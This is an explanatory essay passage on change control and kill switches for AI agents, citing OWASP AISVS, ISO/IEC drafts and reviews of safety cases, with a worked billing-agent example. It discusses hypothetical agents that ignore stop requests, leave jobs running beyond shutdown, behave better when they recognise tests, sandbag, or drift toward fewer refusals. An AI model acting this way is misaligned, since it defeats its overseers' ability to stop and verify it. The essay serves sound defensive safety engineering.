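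A company that rents a model from a provider may not know that the model has changed. The *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, a catalogue of 191 testable requirements from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), covers this case in its change-control chapter, *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*. The chapter's April 2026 text, which predates the stable release, requires a new security evaluation before high-risk use continues if the provider's model, version or routing changes. At the strictest of three levels, the system must refuse to run or wait for explicit approval if the provider does not disclose enough to identify the model. Under FINOS's *Model Version Pinning*, a control for financial software, companies lock each application to a version they have tested. This keeps the evidence valid for as long as the provider offers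 that version.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes AI used inside a safety function from conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. The introduction to the draft, ISO/IEC (2023), warns that continuously improving a model undermines verification and validation, because the function's behaviour moves away from what engineers tested.

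*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) applies a related classification to a system that predicts how hydrogen spreads, to help operators understand the situation. The levels run from A1, where AI makes automated decisions within a safety function, to D, where separation prevents the AI from affecting the function. At level D the model may keep learning in use. Changing such a model would not invalidate the evidence for the safety function, provided the separation holds.

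Experts in AI and in functional safety are writing more detailed ISO/IEC specifications together, according to BSI, the British standards body. The comment period on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains worked examples, closed in April 2026, and the series was still a draft in October.

### A coding agent with two stops

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to fix faults in its billing software. The agent runs as a process on the company's server and has its own credentials for the code and the customer database. The hazard is that it starts altering customer records wrongly. The company requires all of the agent's work to halt within 60 seconds of an operator's decision, and it has two ways to achieve this:

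- **External stop:** a separate program ends the agent's process and revokes its credentials. This takes 20 seconds and does not need the model's cooperation.
- **Compliance:** the agent's standing instructions tell it to stop when an operator sends a signed request. Operators prefer this because the agent can leave the code in working order.

The external stop is a conventional safety function around an AI system. Compliance puts the AI inside the safety function.

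The company now plans an update with a new model and a new tool, but no change to the external stop. The tool lets the agent start jobs on a separate build service, which runs long programs on its own machines. The jobs use the service's account and can last four hours.

After this update, the external stop still ends the agent's process and makes the database reject its credentials within 20 seconds, but any job the agent has already started on the build service keeps running. Before the update, a fault that altered 1,000 records a minute could spoil about 330 before the stop took effect. Now the same fault in a build-service job could spoil 240,000 before the job's four hours ran out. The stop would still pass its old test, just as the tank's shutdown did after the company fitted a bigger pump.

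Okta, which sells access-management software, offers a kill switch for AI agents that has similar limits. According to Okta, using it disables three components. The agent can then obtain no new access tokens, but its existing tokens stay valid until they expire or somebody revokes them. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* argues more broadly that agents choose tools and delegate tasks in ways nobody specified at deployment, and recommends treating shutdown as a system instead of a single event.

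### Describing the change and its effects

The company should list the exact model version, the standing instructions, the memory, every tool and permission, and the account each tool uses, rather than describe the change only as "upgrade to the new model". Comparing the lists from before and after the update shows that the build service's account is new, which is the best clue to the problem.

Without such a list, nobody can tell whether an old safety argument still applies. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. They could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its scaffolding, memory and tools. They also wanted the developer to explain what behaviour would invalidate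 the argument.

In the impact analysis, reviewers then identify what must be true for each stop to work. The external stop works only if all of the agent's work happens inside the agent's process or needs its credentials, which is no longer true with the new tool. A reviewer who checks only whether the update changes the stop's program would miss this problem.

Relying on compliance means assuming that a particular model obeys under particular instructions. The model is new, and the description of the new tool adds to the text it reads, so the old test results no longer apply. The pass criterion is also out of date. Earlier tests required only that the agent take no further action after a request to stop, so an agent that stopped while twelve of its jobs kept running would pass.

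Neither stop will end a job that the agent has left running on the build service, so their failures are not independent. If they were, and the external stop failed once in 1,000 attempts and compliance once in 100, both would fail together once in 100,000.

### Repairing and re-testing the external stop

The external stop now also has to control the build service. If it cancels the jobs first, the agent has up to 20 seconds to start more, so the stop should first block new jobs, then end the process and revoke the credentials, cancel the remaining jobs, and check that nothing is running. The block also has to cover jobs that start other jobs.

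OWASP has similar requirements. Its change-control chapter extends emergency shutdown to tools, credentials and memory. The April 2026 text of its chapter on agents, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, calls for a shutdown that can halt every active agent and prevent new ones from starting, within a preset response time. Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* confirms that the released version kept kill-switch requirements.

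To re-test the stop, engineers start a dozen jobs, including one that starts others, press the button and watch the build service until every job has ended. They should start the jobs themselves, since the agent might not use the tool during the test. They should also repeat the test with the connection to the build service cut. The stop will then fail because it cannot reach the jobs to cancel them. One remedy is to have each job end itself unless its permission to run is renewed every 30 seconds.

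A few dozen well-chosen tests may be enough, because engineers can read the program, trace its connections and test each path. They still need to proof-test the stop regularly, because an expired security certificate could disable it without anyone editing the program.

### How many times must the agent obey?

Engineers cannot trace compliance through a program in this way, so they have to sample it. If the agent ignores a stop request with probability p, the chance that it obeys n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a failure rate below p with 95% confidence, n has to be large enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

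n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The last column assumes that the company changes the model or its instructions twice a week, or 104 times a year.

| Failure rate below | Runs needed without a failure | Runs in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 31,096 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 311,480 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3,115,424 |

If the company wants to allow one failure and still claim a failure rate below 1%, it needs 473 runs, and it should decide this before testing starts. It also can't pool clean runs from several versions. If it has 30 clean runs for each of ten versions, it can claim only a failure rate below about 10% for each version.

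The cost may be manageable. If a run takes ten minutes and costs 50 cents, 2,995 runs cost about $1,500 and take five hours with 100 running at a time. Over a year that comes to about $156,000.

However, the confidence applies to one version at a time. A version that ignores exactly 1% of requests still has a 5% chance of passing 299 runs, and the company tests 104 versions during the year. To keep the risk of passing any such version that year below 5%, it would need 761 clean runs for each version, or about 79,000 in total.

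Making trials realistic and independent is harder than paying for them. Suppose the agent always ignores stop requests in one kind of task out of 20, such as moving a database. If the company draws 299 tasks at random from its real work, it will almost certainly discover the problem. If it instead writes ten test tasks and runs each 30 times, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten will reveal the problem, in which case the 300 clean runs provide little more evidence than ten would.

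### Approval, release and rollback

The person who authorises the update should not be the one who wants the new tool. In OWASP's text, a failed validation blocks deployment automatically unless designated staff override it and record their reasons. Unlike a pump, a coding agent may be able to edit the program that stops it, so the company should keep that program where the agent's credentials do not work.

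OWASP also asks for a gradual release, with automatic rollback if errors or safety alerts exceed agreed limits. The company might give the new version 5% of the agent's tasks at first. If operators normally stop the agent 20 times a month, they will stop the new version only about once a month. A first week without incident would be almost no evidence that either stop works, so the company has to schedule drills during the release.

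Rollback needs planning too. Restoring the old model but leaving the new tool in place creates a combination that nobody has tested. OWASP therefore calls for restoring the weights, configuration and dependencies together. The agent's memory might also still contain notes from the new version that refer to the build service.

The repaired external stop should be an exception. If the company restores the old stop along with the old agent, it can no longer cancel jobs that may still be running. It should roll back the agent first and keep the repaired stop at least until the build service has no jobs left.

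Later changes will affect the two stops differently:

| Change | External stop | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Check what the agent can now reach | New sample |
| Edited instructions | Check what the agent can now reach | New sample |
| New tool or account | Full test | New sample, with the tool in use |
| Build service handles jobs differently | Full test | New sample if the agent sees a difference |
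| Edited stop program | Full test | No new sample |
| No known change | Regular proof test | Occasional drills |

New weights can affect the external stop because a more capable model may use permissions that its predecessor did not use. For example, the old model might have had permission to schedule commands but never done so. If the new model schedules one, the command could run after the agent's process has ended. Engineers can avoid most such surprises by testing the stop against everything the permissions allow, not just what the current model tends to do.

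### Models that keep learning

All of this assumes that the weights stay fixed between updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers continual learning, in which a model's weights change as it works, so users never get exactly the model that the evaluators tested.

Oxford's example is a coding assistant that learns from whether users accept its suggestions. Users sometimes object to a refusal, often with good reason. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant could learn that giving in usually pleases people and gradually refuse less. Nobody would have attacked it or approved the change. The same weights hold its abilities and its safety training, so new learning can overwrite either.

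Oxford suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state and requiring a new evaluation if it exceeds that limit. This is sensible, but the measure of drift has to reflect behaviour. The distance between two sets of weights could be a poor guide, since training on even a small, ordinary-looking dataset can have surprising side effects. Oxford also expresses the hope that researchers will learn to check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals have survived each update, which could reveal damage before behaviour changes. The tools to do this reliably do not exist yet.

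The 299 runs would take half an hour, so they could just about keep up if the billing agent's weights changed every hour. The 2,995 runs would take five hours, during which the weights would change five times. A simpler solution is to let a copy learn while a frozen version does the work, and replace the frozen version only after testing the copy. This gives up some of the speed of continual learning but restores a fixed version to test. Discarding the copies used for testing would also address another of Oxford's concerns, because the model could not learn from the tests how to pass them.

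Oxford did not expect continual learning to reach leading models on a large scale soon. It also distinguished continual learning from memory, where a model looks up stored notes without changing its weights. The distinction matters for repairs because a company can delete a harmful note much more easily than it can remove a harmful habit from the weights. It matters less for testing because a new note can also change what the agent does.

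### Frequent updates and unpredictable effects

Companies may object that they update agents too often for formal review, and full outside review before every update is unrealistic. A single round took Barrett and colleagues roughly four person-months, with six people working about one day a week for three months. At one update a week, the same effort per round would require about 17 full-time reviewers.

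Much of the procedure is quick. Software can compare the lists of tools and accounts and run the compliance tests overnight. The company can save detailed human review for updates that change what the agent can access, and ask outsiders to review the procedure itself periodically.

Updates that look routine should also go through change control. Barrett and colleagues note that in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

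A more serious objection is that nobody can trace which behaviours a change to a model will affect. ISO/IEC's 2023 draft lists the difficulty of separating particular behaviours as a verification problem. The company therefore has good reason to sample compliance again, whatever the impact analysis finds. It also has reason to rely mainly on the external stop, where engineers can still trace the effects of a change.

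The external stop has limits too, because somebody has to notice the problem and press the button, and a stop that takes 20 seconds can't prevent a command from deleting a database in two seconds. OWASP's text, even at its most basic level, requires the system to wait for human approval before taking irreversible actions.

### If the model recognises the test

A model may behave better when it appears to be under test, even without intending to deceive anyone. Oxford notes that a model could learn to be more cautious under formal questions and systematic probing than in ordinary use. Barrett and colleagues criticised the DeepMind safety case partly for lacking proof that the model had not deliberately underperformed.

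Suppose the billing agent ignores 5% of stop requests in real work, but recognises 90% of tests and obeys every stop request in those. It will fail only 0.5% of test runs, so it has a 22% chance of passing 299 in a row. If it recognises every test, it will pass any number of runs.

The best remedy is to send unannounced stop requests during real work. If the agent does 1,000 tasks a week and the company stops one in 20, the company will have 299 results after six weeks. If it also updates the agent twice a week, those results will be spread over a dozen versions. Each version would get only 25 stop requests, enough to support a claim that its failure rate is below about 11%. The company has to interrupt more work, update less often, or accept weaker evidence of compliance.

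Whether the model can recognise a test matters much less for the external stop, which ends the process either way. The agent could still start outside jobs in real work but not during tests, which is another reason for the engineers to start those jobs themselves.

### When review becomes paperwork

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites Kelly's 2008 criticism of "safety case shelf-ware", documents that people write and then leave on a shelf. The paper rejects the idea that a developer can present one convincing safety case and then stop testing, since keeping the argument up to date is among the most basic principles of safety engineering. That is a fair account of the principle, but Kelly's criticism implies that not everyone followed it. Barrett and colleagues likewise warn against treating a safety case as a "compliance deliverable".

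The forms at Geismar show that this danger is real, and adding questions to a form will not remove it. A company can measure it by occasionally submitting a change request with a deliberate flaw, such as a tool that uses an undeclared account. If reviewers approve five out of ten such requests, they are missing a good share of real flaws too. The company should withdraw the flawed requests before anyone acts on them.
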